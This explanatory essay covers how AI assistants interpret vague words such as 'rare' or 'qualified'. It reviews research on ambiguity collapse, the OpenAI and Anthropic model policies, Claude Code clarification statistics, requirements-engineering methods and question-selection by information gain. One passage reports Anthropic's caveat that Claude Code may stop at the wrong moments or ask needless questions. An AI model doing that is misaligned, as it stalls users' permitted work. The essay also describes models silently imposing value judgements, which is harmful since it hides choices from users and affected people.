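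The rule in the table works poorly for the birdwatcher's request in two ways. It treats all surviving answers as equally likely and equally important, but a vague word like *rare* allows many slightly different cutoffs, so an assistant that followed the rule would nearly always ask. It also leaves out meanings that a model recognizes but cannot act on, a limit that Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the assistant realizes that *rare* could mean rare in the region but has no access to regional checklists. Only the log-based answer survives, so under the rule the assistant answers from the log without mentioning the region, even though the birdwatcher might have been able to supply the checklists.

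Neither method estimates how probable each meaning is. An assistant could run the request many times and count how often each meaning comes up, but this would measure how the model usually interprets the request, not what the user meant. In the stock-market experiment, every agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 measured *efficiency* the same way, which would suggest a *p* of zero, yet most agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured it differently. Records of how often users correct a particular choice would be better evidence.

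The number of changed results is also a poor guide to *L*. Of the four rules for *rare*, the one that counts individuals and the one that counts outings differ on only one species, the waxwing. If the waxwings were the most exciting birds she saw all year, that one missing row would matter more to her than ten changes elsewhere.

### Words that carry a value judgement

A manager asks an assistant to pick the most *qualified* applicants from a stack of CVs, and a parent asks whether a film is *appropriate* for a child. Both words are vague, and defining them means deciding what ought to count. If the assistant measures *qualified* by years of uninterrupted experience, it ranks people who took time off to raise children below equally skilled applicants who did not, and nothing in the CVs shows whether that is right.

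The cost formulas work poorly when a manager hasn't yet thought about what makes someone qualified. They take *p* as the chance of guessing wrongly what the user means, but this manager doesn't have a meaning in mind for the assistant to guess. A question is then useful because it prompts the manager to decide. Much of the loss also falls on applicants, who have no say in the definition.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for what happens when a model settles such a word by itself. Their argument has roughly this form:

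1. Some words have several legitimate meanings, and no fact about language makes one of them correct.
2. People usually settle these words by comparing meanings, arguing and giving reasons, and they benefit from doing so.
3. When someone asks a language model to apply such a word, it tends to pick one meaning and give a confident result.
4. The user then gets a result without the comparison, the argument or the reasons.
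5. Relying on models in this way can therefore harm people's thinking, the information they act on, and the meanings they share.

The first premise rules out easy cases, such as *bank* in a sentence about a river. For the second, the paper uses an example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Before law school rankings became dominant in the United States, applicants typically worked out what they wanted from a legal education while reading about the schools' aims and visiting campuses. A ranking lets applicants skip this. The third premise has good support, since the models Su and Cardie tested answered nearly all ambiguous questions directly, though newer models do better when something signals the ambiguity.

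The fourth premise, that the user would have done the comparing and arguing without the model, is the weakest. A careful hiring panel might have, but a manager with 200 CVs and one afternoon to read them might just as easily have skimmed for familiar employers. In that case the model replaces one unexamined definition with another, and the user loses less than the argument suggests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument with examples and don't measure how often people lose something.

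### What can go wrong

The clearest risk is that users don't learn that their wording was open to interpretation. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depict "sex acts", and staff asked ChatGPT about the books instead of reading each one. The Bible is a borderline case, because some passages at least hint at such acts. A yes or no answer hides this, so the district doesn't learn that a person should look at the book. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "epistemic narrowing", a term that also covers cases in which the user isn't told about a second meaning.

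A related risk, "normative smuggling", arises when a model's value judgement looks like a plain fact. A manager who receives a ranked list of qualified applicants may take the ranking for a measurement and not realise that it reflects the software's choice of what to value. A manager who saw that choice might have overruled it.

Other risks concern who has the authority to decide what a word means. In an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as *landscaping*, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT. It answered yes, with a tidy explanation, though other wordings of the question produced the opposite answer. Lawyers can't appeal against the training behind a model's definition as they can against a judge's reasons for one.

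Over time, one model's reading of a word may become hard to change. If researchers use a model to label posts as *toxic* and publish the data, later studies may treat those labels as the truth. The most speculative risk is that people will lose patience with open questions because a model always settles them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue this by analogy with other technologies, citing, for example, a finding that habitual GPS users form weaker memories of routes.

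### The objection that every answer must settle on something

An assistant has to settle on a meaning for a vague word to finish a task. A list of books has to include the Bible or leave it out, and a manager can interview only so many people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this, and object only when a particular choice causes one of the harms they list. Their claim is therefore more plausible than a blanket objection, but harder to apply, because an assistant has to predict which choices will do harm.

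An assistant can choose a meaning and tell the user which one it chose. For example, it can rank job applicants by experience, say so in the first line, and add that ranking by work samples would put two other people in the top five. When a parent asks whether a film is appropriate, it can describe the violence and language and leave the decision to the parent, who knows the child.

For large jobs, the paper mentions a procedure from content moderation. Dave Willner, who has worked in that field, described having a model judge each post against several rewordings of the same platform rule. The system accepts verdicts that agree and sends posts with mixed verdicts to the people who write the rules. The Iowa district could have used ChatGPT in this way and had staff read only the books with mixed verdicts. As in the test with rival programs, people spend time only where the wording changes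 the result. The procedure would miss a book that the model misjudged in the same way under every version of the rule.

### Do all models give the same answer?

One risk in the paper is "monoculture", in which every system defines a word the same way and its other meanings gradually disappear. The evidence from AI analysts only partly supports this. In the stock-market experiment, the choice of measure depended heavily on the model, so people may well come to share a definition with users of the same model but not with users of other models.

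Gur-Arieh and colleagues report similar disagreement, citing research in which He and colleagues had a panel of models apply rules from Anthropic's guidance for its AI. The models disagreed in 85 percent of scenarios about what benefits humanity. Different models also use incompatible definitions of *hate speech*. But how much models agree seems to depend on the word. When someone asks for "prominent figures" in a field, models give the same few names in every language.

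The paper responds that a choice is hidden whether or not models agree. If they agree, the shared answer looks like the only correct one, and if they disagree, each user still sees a single answer and doesn't learn that another model would have given a different one. This fairly defends the complaint about hidden choices, which doesn't depend on uniformity. It doesn't support the prediction that meanings will converge, and the paper also warns that people will talk past each other because their models define *equality* differently. Meanings could converge for some words and diverge for others, but the same word can't do both among the same people.

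If two models define *qualified* differently, that is easily obtained evidence that an assistant should ask the user what the word means, or at least state which definition it chose.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." Under the accompanying text, the model should make a comparison like the one above, weighing the consequences of a wrong assumption against the time and effort of asking. Usually it should attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is especially unclear.

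This rule belongs to the lowest of five levels of authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the context of a conversation can override rules at this level even without an explicit instruction. A company that builds an app on the model can therefore easily turn the questions off.

OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The main changes concern teenagers, false premises in questions and how models describe their own limits, and the notes mention no change to the rule on asking. An update in September 2025 added the principles that agents should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, openly or by implication, and should minimize and disclose irreversible actions.

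The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes an example. A user asks the assistant to analyse customer feedback with an outside service and post a summary to a public blog. A good reply describes the planned steps, including removing personal details and showing the user a draft before publication, and asks whether the plan sounds right. Posting the summary immediately counts as a violation. In terms of the formulas, the assistant states its choices while *r* is still small.

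The same version forbids a model from asking what a user intends in order to decide whether to refuse. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb and doesn't suggest any plan to build one, the model should calculate it without asking about their plans. So the model may ask the birdwatcher what *rare* means, but not whether the list is for an honest purpose.

Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. Under it, Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks that Claude carries out alone, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as sending a question without stopping or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should take special care before doing anything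 destructive.

The two policies are similar. Both companies treat asking questions as having a downside, prefer a reasonable attempt in ordinary cases, and want more caution before irreversible actions. OpenAI places more emphasis on telling the user what would improve the answer, and Anthropic on keeping long tasks moving. Neither company gives a number for *p* or *L*, and phrases like "especially unclear" and "genuine ambiguity" are vague, so each model has to set its own cutoff.

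OpenAI also warns that the Model Spec is partly a target and usually describes behaviour it expects its models to reach within about three months. The company argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and autonomous.

### How often Claude Code asks, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

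The researchers had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 completed turns by why the agent had stopped. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
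| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The 13 percent is a share of the stops, so it doesn't show how often Claude Code asks when a request is vague. Some of the choices between approaches may also have been about what the user meant, since "Should I count outings or individual birds?" could go in either category. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the figures.

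Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. In some of these cases, the agent had presumably guessed and a question would have helped. Only 5 percent of interruptions came from users who had changed their minds about what they wanted.

New users allowed the agent to act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to prefer watching and correcting the agent to approving steps in advance, which makes sense when mistakes are quick to fix. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a wrong guess usually wasted little time. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more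 than 45 minutes by January 2026, and a wrong definition at the start of one of those would waste far more.

Nearly all of this is programming, where users can run the result and see whether it works. The birdwatcher can't test her page for missing rare birds in the same way, so she is probably less likely than a programmer to catch a wrong guess, and she has more to gain from a question or a clearly stated choice.

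## How software engineers make vague requirements testable

Clients asked software engineers for "fast" and "user-friendly" systems long before AI assistants existed. Engineers call each of a client's requests a requirement. A requirement is testable if the client and the developers can check whether the finished system meets it without arguing over its meaning.

Glinz (2008), in *A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements*, gives the example of a client who asks for a "highly available" system. If the client means day and night but the developers think of 23 hours per working day, they deliver too little, and the phrase is too vague to show who is right. If the client would be satisfied with 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. on working days, developers who build a round-the-clock system waste money.

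### Lists of words to avoid

The simplest precaution is to keep vague words out of the document. The international standard for requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), has a clause on wording, and ISO/IEC/IEEE confirmed this edition as current in April 2025. Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, drew nine categories of risky wording from the 2011 edition. Five of them concern vague words:

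| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | user friendly, easy to use, cost effective |
| Ambiguous adverbs and adjectives | almost always, significant, minimal |
| Loopholes | as far as possible |
| Open-ended terms | sufficient accuracy |
| Superlatives | the highest resolution |

Femmer and colleagues built a program, Smella, that marks vague words in requirements much as a spell checker marks misspellings. To find most of them, it reduces each word to its dictionary form and looks that up in a list, which lets it flag *useful* but not *use*. The researchers tried it on requirements from three companies and a university. On average, 59 percent of its flags were correct and it found 82 percent of the problems, though both figures varied widely.

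Flagging a risky word doesn't show the writer how to replace it. *Automated Smell Detection and Recommendation in Natural Language Requirements* (2023) describes Paska, a later tool that also suggests a sentence pattern for repairing each faulty requirement. The pattern can show where a number is needed, but the client still has to supply the number.

### Fit criteria

In the Volere method, the writer gives each requirement a fit criterion. Robertson and Robertson (2009), in *Atomic Requirements*, define this as a measurement that lets people test objectively whether a solution fits the requirement. O'Reilly's *Fit Criteria and Rationale* gives the example of a rope "of a suitable size", a requirement that people can test with a tape measure once the writer changes it to 2 centimetres thick and 2 metres long. If the writer cannot find a fit criterion, Atlantic Systems Guild's *Volere Template*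 (2003) treats the requirement as ambiguous or poorly understood.

The criterion goes on a card with the reason for the requirement and the name of the person who asked for it. One of Robertson and Robertson's cards covers a library system that must identify a borrower's "outstanding" books. The word could mean every book the borrower still has or only the overdue ones. Under the fit criterion, a loan is outstanding if its expiry date is today or earlier. The stated reason is that librarians need to know which loans are overdue before they extend one. A book due back today isn't normally overdue, so the criterion and the reason don't quite match. Because both are on the card, the chief librarian who asked for the feature can see the mismatch and object.

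A card like this for the birdwatcher might have "seen on under 5 percent of outings" as the criterion and "I want to notice birds I seldom see" as the reason.

### Starting from the goal

In the goal-question-metric approach, managers first set a goal, then turn it into questions they can answer with numbers, and only then decide what data to collect. *Measurement Frameworks and Standards* credits the approach to Vic Basili and his colleagues at Maryland University, who wanted to prevent the common mistake of companies collecting measurements without a clear objective.

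For the bird page, the goal might be to help the birdwatcher notice species she rarely sees. The question would be how often she sees each species, and the metric would be the share of outings on which she sees it. The metric leaves out the number of individual birds because the question doesn't require it. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed mostly worked in the opposite direction, starting from the data columns they already had.

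### "The page should load quickly", from start to finish

Tom Gilb, a consultant, developed a more detailed method for turning qualities into numbers. His *How to Quantify Quality* (2005) separates the scale, which defines what to measure and in what units, from the meter, the practical way to measure it. The person writing the requirement then marks levels on the scale, including the past level, the goal, and the level that counts as failure.

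Suppose the birdwatcher tells her assistant that "the page should load quickly". Gilb's method starts with a short statement of ambition, so the assistant asks why she needs the speed. She wants to check a bird on her phone at the reservoir before it flies away.

A first attempt at a scale might be "seconds to load", which leaves open when the clock stops. Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage* describes how a developer and a user can then disagree about whether a system is fast enough, because the developer stops the clock when a report begins to appear and the user stops it when the whole report has appeared. The birdwatcher needs the yellow highlighting, so her clock should run until the last yellow row appears. Gilb would also have her specify the conditions, such as the place and the size of the log, because she can learn little from a time on home wi-fi about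 how fast the log loads at the reservoir.

For the meter, she loads the page 20 times on her own phone over four mornings. The slowest load takes 9 seconds and the other 19 take no more than 6. She finds 6 seconds too slow, would tolerate 4 and would be happy with 2. The finished specification, with these invented figures, looks like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ambition | Check a bird on the phone before it flies away |
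| Scale | Seconds from tapping the link until the last yellow row appears |
| Conditions | At the reservoir, on mobile data, with 1,200 sightings in the log |
| Meter | 20 loads over four mornings |
| Past | 95% of loads within 6 seconds |
| Fail | Fewer than 95% of loads within 4 seconds |
| Goal | 95% of loads within 2 seconds |

The assistant speeds up the page, and she repeats the test. Seventeen loads take 0.8 seconds each, and the other three take 1.5, 1.8 and 9 seconds. Nineteen of the 20 loads, or 95 percent, finish within 2 seconds, so the page just meets the goal. It would have failed if the goal had been for every load to take less than 2 seconds. One more slow load would also have made it miss the 95 percent target, so 20 loads are too few to test that target with confidence.

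She may also find that the 9-second wait annoys her more than all the others combined, and add a limit on the longest wait. Gilb expects changes like this, and advises using early feedback from colleagues and field tests to improve scales and meters.

### Whether every requirement needs a number

Gilb says people can express every quality in numbers. Glinz objects mainly to the cost. Under one international standard, putting numbers on "user friendly" means setting targets for 28 measures and later checking them all. Even those don't include how often users give up, which is important for a website where untrained customers track their orders. Measuring only a few of the 28 is cheaper, but developers may then neglect the rest and produce a system that is worse overall than one built without numbers.

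Some measures are too expensive to use at all. A natural measure of how *portable* a program is, meaning how easily developers can move it to another kind of computer, would be

portability = 1 − (effort to move it) / (effort to rebuild it from scratch).

If moving a program takes 20 days and rebuilding it takes 100, the score is 0.8. But a company would have to do both jobs to measure this directly.

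Glinz recommends choosing the form of each requirement by its risk, which depends on how likely a failure is, how much damage it would do, and how important the person who wants the requirement is. Numbers suit high-risk requirements. The writer can leave out a requirement that everyone already agrees on, just as a car buyer doesn't ask for an engine in the contract. For requirements in between, it may be enough to give an example, such as "as attractive as our competitor's product", or a general instruction, like one a manager gives to an assistant she trusts.

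The two positions overlap, because Gilb also tells people to specify only as much detail as is useful. Neither position has strong evidence. In *Agile Methods*, Gilb and Brodie report impressive results at a Norwegian company that used numerical requirements for its Confirmit product, but Gilb and his son had taught the company the method. Glinz points out that many successful products never had fully numerical requirements. Neither observation shows how the same project would have gone with the other approach.

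### What changes in a chat with an assistant

All these methods rely on a paid analyst to write the requirements and a client with time to discuss them. An AI assistant can do this writing for almost no money, filling in a Volere card or the table above in seconds, and an agent could run many of the timing tests itself. But every question still takes the user's time and attention. A company about to sign a large contract may send staff to a workshop on the wording, while the birdwatcher expects her page within minutes.

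The methods also need a client who can answer, and even professionals often can't. In *Using AI for Better Requirements*, Gilb (2024) complains that most graduates in computing and management start work without knowing how to put numbers on important qualities. The birdwatcher could judge *quickly* by waiting for a page and noticing when she became impatient, but no similar experience would give her a cutoff for *rare*.

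Glinz's lower-effort options have a different weakness in a chat. A manager can give a human assistant a general instruction because she has seen how that assistant handled earlier tasks. In a new chat, the AI assistant may have no information about the birdwatcher, and she may know little about how it usually interprets her words. A general instruction is therefore riskier there than between colleagues, though it is what most people type.

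### HiddenLens: from a flagged word to a rewritten requirement

*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) combines several of these steps in one tool. It looks for assumptions in a requirement before anyone writes the code, unlike AssumptionMiner, which looks for them in finished code. Its six layers work on a sentence such as "The system shall process user requests quickly" as follows.

The first layer looks for unclear words with BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model. BERT uses attention weights, numbers that control how much one word affects the processing of another. HiddenLens scores each word *w* by how evenly these weights are spread:

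*H*(*w*) = −Σ α<sub>ij</sub> log α<sub>ij</sub>

Here α<sub>ij</sub> is the average weight that one part of the network, head *j* of layer *i*, gives to the word. If there were only four weights, the score would be 1.39 if each were 0.25, and 0.17 if one were 0.97 and the other three were 0.01. The tool treats an even spread as a sign of unclear meaning, and flags up to four words whose scores are more than 60 percent of the highest in the sentence.

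In the second layer, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, writes out the assumption hidden in each flagged word, what could go wrong if that assumption is false, and a question for the analyst. For *quickly*, the question might be what response time is acceptable and with how many people using the system. The third layer sorts the assumption into one of six categories, such as performance or security.

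The fourth layer offers three to five possible answers. For *quickly*, they could include a limit of 200 milliseconds (a fifth of a second), a limit of 500 milliseconds for 95 percent of requests, and a limit of one second at the busiest times. In the fifth layer, the analyst picks an answer, writes another, or asks for the question in plainer English. The sixth layer replaces the vague word with the confirmed answer. In the paper's example, the system must now process at least 95 percent of requests within 200 milliseconds while 1,000 people use it at once.

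The analyst's confirmation matters because the numbers are the model's guesses. For a requirement that doctors can update patient records "quickly", the paper's assumed limit is 500 ms. In its hospital case study, where doctors can "view and update" the records quickly, the assumed limit is 2 seconds, but the limit in the rewritten requirement is 200 ms. An analyst with no firm opinion may accept whatever the tool offers, as most experts did in the Anthropic experiment with assigned outcome measures.

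The first layer flags at least one word even in a clear requirement, because it flags any word that scores above 60 percent of the sentence's highest score, and the highest-scoring word always does. The last layer's substitution can also make the sentence ungrammatical. In one sample output, administrators must "update at least 95% of staff schedules staff schedules regularly", which repeats a phrase and still contains the vague word *regularly*.

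Singh and colleagues tested how well HiddenLens finds assumptions in 312 requirements with 847 labelled assumptions. In the table, precision is the share of reported assumptions that matched a label, recall is the share of labelled assumptions that the method found, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of vague words | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Adapted version of QuARS, an older checking tool | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
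| Llama alone, without examples | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| HiddenLens, without examples | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HiddenLens, with examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| HiddenLens, with examples of step-by-step reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement over the word list comes from using a large language model and giving it good examples. Adding the BERT layer raised F1 by only 0.03. The scores are uncertain because the paper describes the labelling as manual in one place and as the work of a language model in another. If a model wrote the labels, the test partly measures whether two models make the same assumptions. The paper describes how practitioners rated the assumptions for relevance, clarity and usefulness, but doesn't report their ratings. The evaluation doesn't test whether 200 ms was what a client wanted, or whether the rewritten requirements led to better software.

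### Whether asking better questions produces better software

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the link between the questions a coding agent asks and the software it builds. They built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the full requirements. A separate copy of Luna checks each reply and returns faulty ones for correction before they reach the agent.

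When the agent decides it has asked enough questions, the researchers save everything it has learned and start two separate runs from that point. In one, the agent writes the software, and it succeeds at a task only if the software passes every test. In the other, the agent answers about five questions per task on what the client wants, scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a wrong one. The runs are separate so that these questions can't give the agent hints about the software.

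| Model | Tasks completed | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

Models that understood the client better generally completed more tasks, but this alone doesn't show that the understanding helped, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both. (With 100 tasks, the differences among the top few models could also be chance.) A better test is to give the same model different amounts of information, which Li and colleagues did with two of the cheaper models:

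| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, with questions | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Clarification therefore improved the software by a wide margin, but CONTRA's better questions barely improved the finished programs. Agents could guess less in the Upwork experiment, because its tasks hid details such as the inputs and outputs that the tests relied on. The researchers told agents to ask about these details, so some of the improvement probably came from collecting facts that no agent could have guessed, rather than from interpreting vague words. CONTRA also started from a model that could already ask questions, whereas the agents in the first row of this table could ask none.

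The agents stopped asking questions too early. By the end of a typical conversation, they had fully learned only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Even with the full requirements, Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash failed a quarter or more of the tasks. In one task, Luna correctly explained that its program should reject badly formed data but accept an empty history, then wrote a program that converted one kind of badly formed data into an empty history and accepted it.

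Real conversations would probably go less smoothly, because the simulated client always had an answer and, unlike a human client, had a model checking its replies. That model sent back 561 of the 4,418 replies for revision, and 46 percent of those went from wrong to right.

### Early numbers or an early prototype

A common objection to defining requirements precisely at the start is that the definition can be wrong. Clients may choose a number before they have seen anything, and developers then build to that number and test against it. Developers can instead build a prototype, a rough working version that the client tries before anyone settles the definition. Agents make this much faster than it used to be. The birdwatcher could see a page with 40 yellow rows a few minutes after asking for the page, and she might learn more about what she means by *rare* from those rows than from a question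 about percentages.

Li and colleagues found some evidence for settling requirements early. They compared agents that asked all their questions before coding with agents that could also ask while coding. Luna completed 49 percent of the tasks when it asked first and 26 percent when it could keep asking. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39 and 13 percent. They suggest that agents that keep asking may confuse old assumptions with newer answers. They also found that in the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period.

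This evidence is of little use for judging prototypes, however. The simulated client had fixed requirements and answered questions instead of trying out a draft, so the study could not test whether trying a draft changes what a client wants. Although 69 percent of the missing requirements came up early, the rest came up later, perhaps in some cases because the client had seen part of the work. Li and colleagues leave changing requirements to future research.

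By contrast, the volunteer who wanted *affordable* countries and the data scientist who defined animal diseases with vets each refined a definition by looking at results. Neither was compared with a group that had to define everything first. When users interrupted Claude Code, it was rarely because they had changed their minds about the aim, but most were programmers who may have already known what they wanted.

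People can also use early numbers and prototypes together. *Bad numbers beat good words*, a principle in *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list*, is based on the idea that people can systematically improve a poor number, so they must treat it as provisional. This is easy for the bird page, since the agent can change 5 percent to 3 percent in seconds and the birdwatcher can look at the rows again. It is much harder once a contract depends on the number or developers have spent months building a system to meet it.

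## Learning the user's meaning from questions and examples

People can often judge a case without knowing what rule they are using. The birdwatcher can say at once whether the waxwings were a rare sight, even if she has never thought about her birds in percentages. An assistant may therefore learn more by asking her about particular sightings than by asking "How do you define *rare*?", which requires her to state a general rule.

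People also state rules they don't follow. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people to describe which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. GPT-4 was slightly worse at predicting which addresses participants would accept when it had their descriptions than when it had none, though the difference may be noise.

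Alternatively, the assistant can ask about specific cases and work out the rule from the answers. It can ask whether one borderline bird is rare, which of two birds is rarer, or which species in a batch the birdwatcher would mark as rare.

### Two birds that separate four rules

The four rules for *rare* in the species table disagree about particular birds, so her answers about a few of them can show which rule is closest to what she means:

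| Rule | Waxwing | Pheasant | Barn owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 individuals in the log | not rare | rare | rare |
| Seen on under 5% of outings | rare | rare | rare |
| On under 5% of regional checklists | rare | not rare | rare |
| On the UK Red List | not rare | not rare | not rare |

No two rules classify both the waxwing and the pheasant the same way. If she says that the waxwing is rare and the pheasant isn't, only the regional checklists fit. The barn owl is a worse choice because it is rare under three of the four rules, so her answer would only show whether the Red List fits. A question about the kingfisher wouldn't help, since it isn't rare under any of the rules.

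Asking about the barn owl is still a useful check on whether she means any of the four rules. The waxwing and pheasant questions can't test this, because every possible pair of answers fits one of the rules. If she calls the waxwing rare but neither the pheasant nor the barn owl, none of the rules fits. She may be thinking of winter visitors, which waxwings are in Britain and barn owls generally are not.

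Comparisons suit words like *important*, where the order matters more than a cutoff. Two choices can narrow down *w*, the weight given to the sender in the earlier email formula. If the user would rather see the colleague's request than the tax notice, *w* must be above 0.44. If she would also rather see the request than her sister's news, *w* must be below 0.67.

Her choices can also show that the formula itself is wrong. If she puts both the tax notice and her sister's news ahead of the colleague's request, no value of *w* fits, because it would have to be both below 0.44 and above 0.67. A formula that takes the higher of the two scores does rank the emails that way, so the assistant should try that instead of adjusting the weight. But comparisons can't show where to set a cutoff, because the birdwatcher may find waxwings rarer than pheasants and consider both rare, or neither.

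Having the user mark a batch of birds gives the assistant more information, but takes longer. Most birds in a random batch will also be clear cases that any reasonable cutoff would classify the same way. Once the assistant knows which quantity she means, it can find the cutoff with far fewer questions.

### Finding a cutoff in six answers

Suppose the log contains 60 species and the assistant ranks them by how many outings she saw them on, rarest first. The number of rare species could be anything from 0 to 60, so there are 61 possibilities. In a binary search, the assistant asks about a species near the middle of the remaining range, and each answer removes about half the possibilities. Six answers can separate up to 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possibilities, so six questions are enough.

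| Is this species rare? | Her answer | Possible numbers of rare species |
|---|---|---|
| 30th | no | 0 to 29 |
| 15th | no | 0 to 14 |
| 7th | yes | 7 to 14 |
| 11th | yes | 11 to 14 |
| 13th | no | 11 or 12 |
| 12th | yes | 12 |

If she saw the 12th species on 5 of her 120 outings and the 13th, the kingfisher, on 6, she has set the cutoff at "under 5 percent of outings" without having to name a percentage.

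The search never goes back to an earlier answer, so one mistake can make the final cutoff badly wrong. Suppose she calls the 30th species rare because it is a favourite of hers. The search then considers only cutoffs of 30 or more. She answers no to every later question, and the page ends up with 30 yellow species instead of 12. If she made mistakes at random on one answer in ten, the chance of getting all six right would be 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53 percent. Real mistakes probably happen mostly near the boundary, where they add or remove only a species or two.

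Ranking the birds by the wrong quantity does more damage. If she means rare in the region, she will call the waxwing (seen on one outing) rare, the pheasant (two outings) not rare and the barn owl (three outings) rare. No cutoff on outings can match those answers. A binary search would not detect the mismatch. It never asks a question that her earlier answers already settle, so even random answers would fit some cutoff.

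The assistant can guard against both problems by asking one or two questions about birds that the search has already placed. After the search above, the pheasant is well inside the yellow group. If she says that it isn't rare, the assistant should reconsider the quantity before adjusting the cutoff.

### Choosing the most informative question

Binary search is a special case of a more general method. The assistant keeps a list of candidate definitions, gives each a probability, and asks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

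H(*D*) = −Σ *p*(*d*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*d*) is the probability of definition *d*, and the sum covers all the candidates. Four equally likely rules have an entropy of 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

gain = H(*D*) − Σ P(*a*) × H(*D* | *a*)

P(*a*) is the probability of answer *a*, and H(*D* | *a*) is the entropy that would remain after it. If the four rules for *rare* are equally likely, the entropy starts at 2 bits. Either answer about the waxwing leaves two rules, or 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. For the barn owl, a yes has probability 3/4 and leaves three rules, or 1.58 bits, while a no leaves one rule and no entropy. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

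The best question depends on what the assistant already believes. For example, after an earlier conversation, the assistant might believe there is a 50 percent chance that she means outings, a 30 percent chance that she means checklists, and a 10 percent chance each for individuals and the Red List.

| Question about | Gain if all rules are equally likely | Gain with these beliefs |
|---|---|---|
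| Waxwing | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Pheasant | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Barn owl | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Kingfisher | 0 | 0 |

The pheasant is now the best choice because the two most likely rules classify it differently, while both classify the waxwing as rare.

The method can also allow for mistaken answers. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, a yes about the waxwing raises the outings and checklist rules from 25 to 45 percent each and lowers the other two to 5 percent each, so a later answer can still raise them. The assistant then learns less from each answer. The expected gain from asking about the waxwing falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

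People's sense of a good question agrees fairly well with the formula. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) compared two models' questions at each of 200 points in dialogues where a model was narrowing down a set of candidates. A human judge who didn't know which model wrote each question preferred the one with the higher expected gain in 76.5 percent of the pairs. According to the paper, the score doesn't capture everything that makes a question informative. The score also doesn't account for whether the user can answer, so a question about market share by region would score well even if she had no idea.

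A question can also settle something that doesn't affect the result. *VISTA* (2026), a method for predicting people's values from a few survey answers, therefore scores each question by how much its answer should reveal about the responses the system has to predict. For the bird page, the system would have to predict which rows she wants in yellow. *VISTA* stops asking once the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best score at the start, so some people get fewer questions than others.

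These calculations depend on the list of candidate rules. If she means winter visitors and that rule isn't on the list, a wrong rule may end up with a high probability.

### Letting a language model write the questions

A language model can question the user without starting from a list of candidate rules. Li, Tamkin and colleagues call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model reads the conversation and writes the next question. Afterwards, a model uses the whole conversation to predict how the user would judge new cases.

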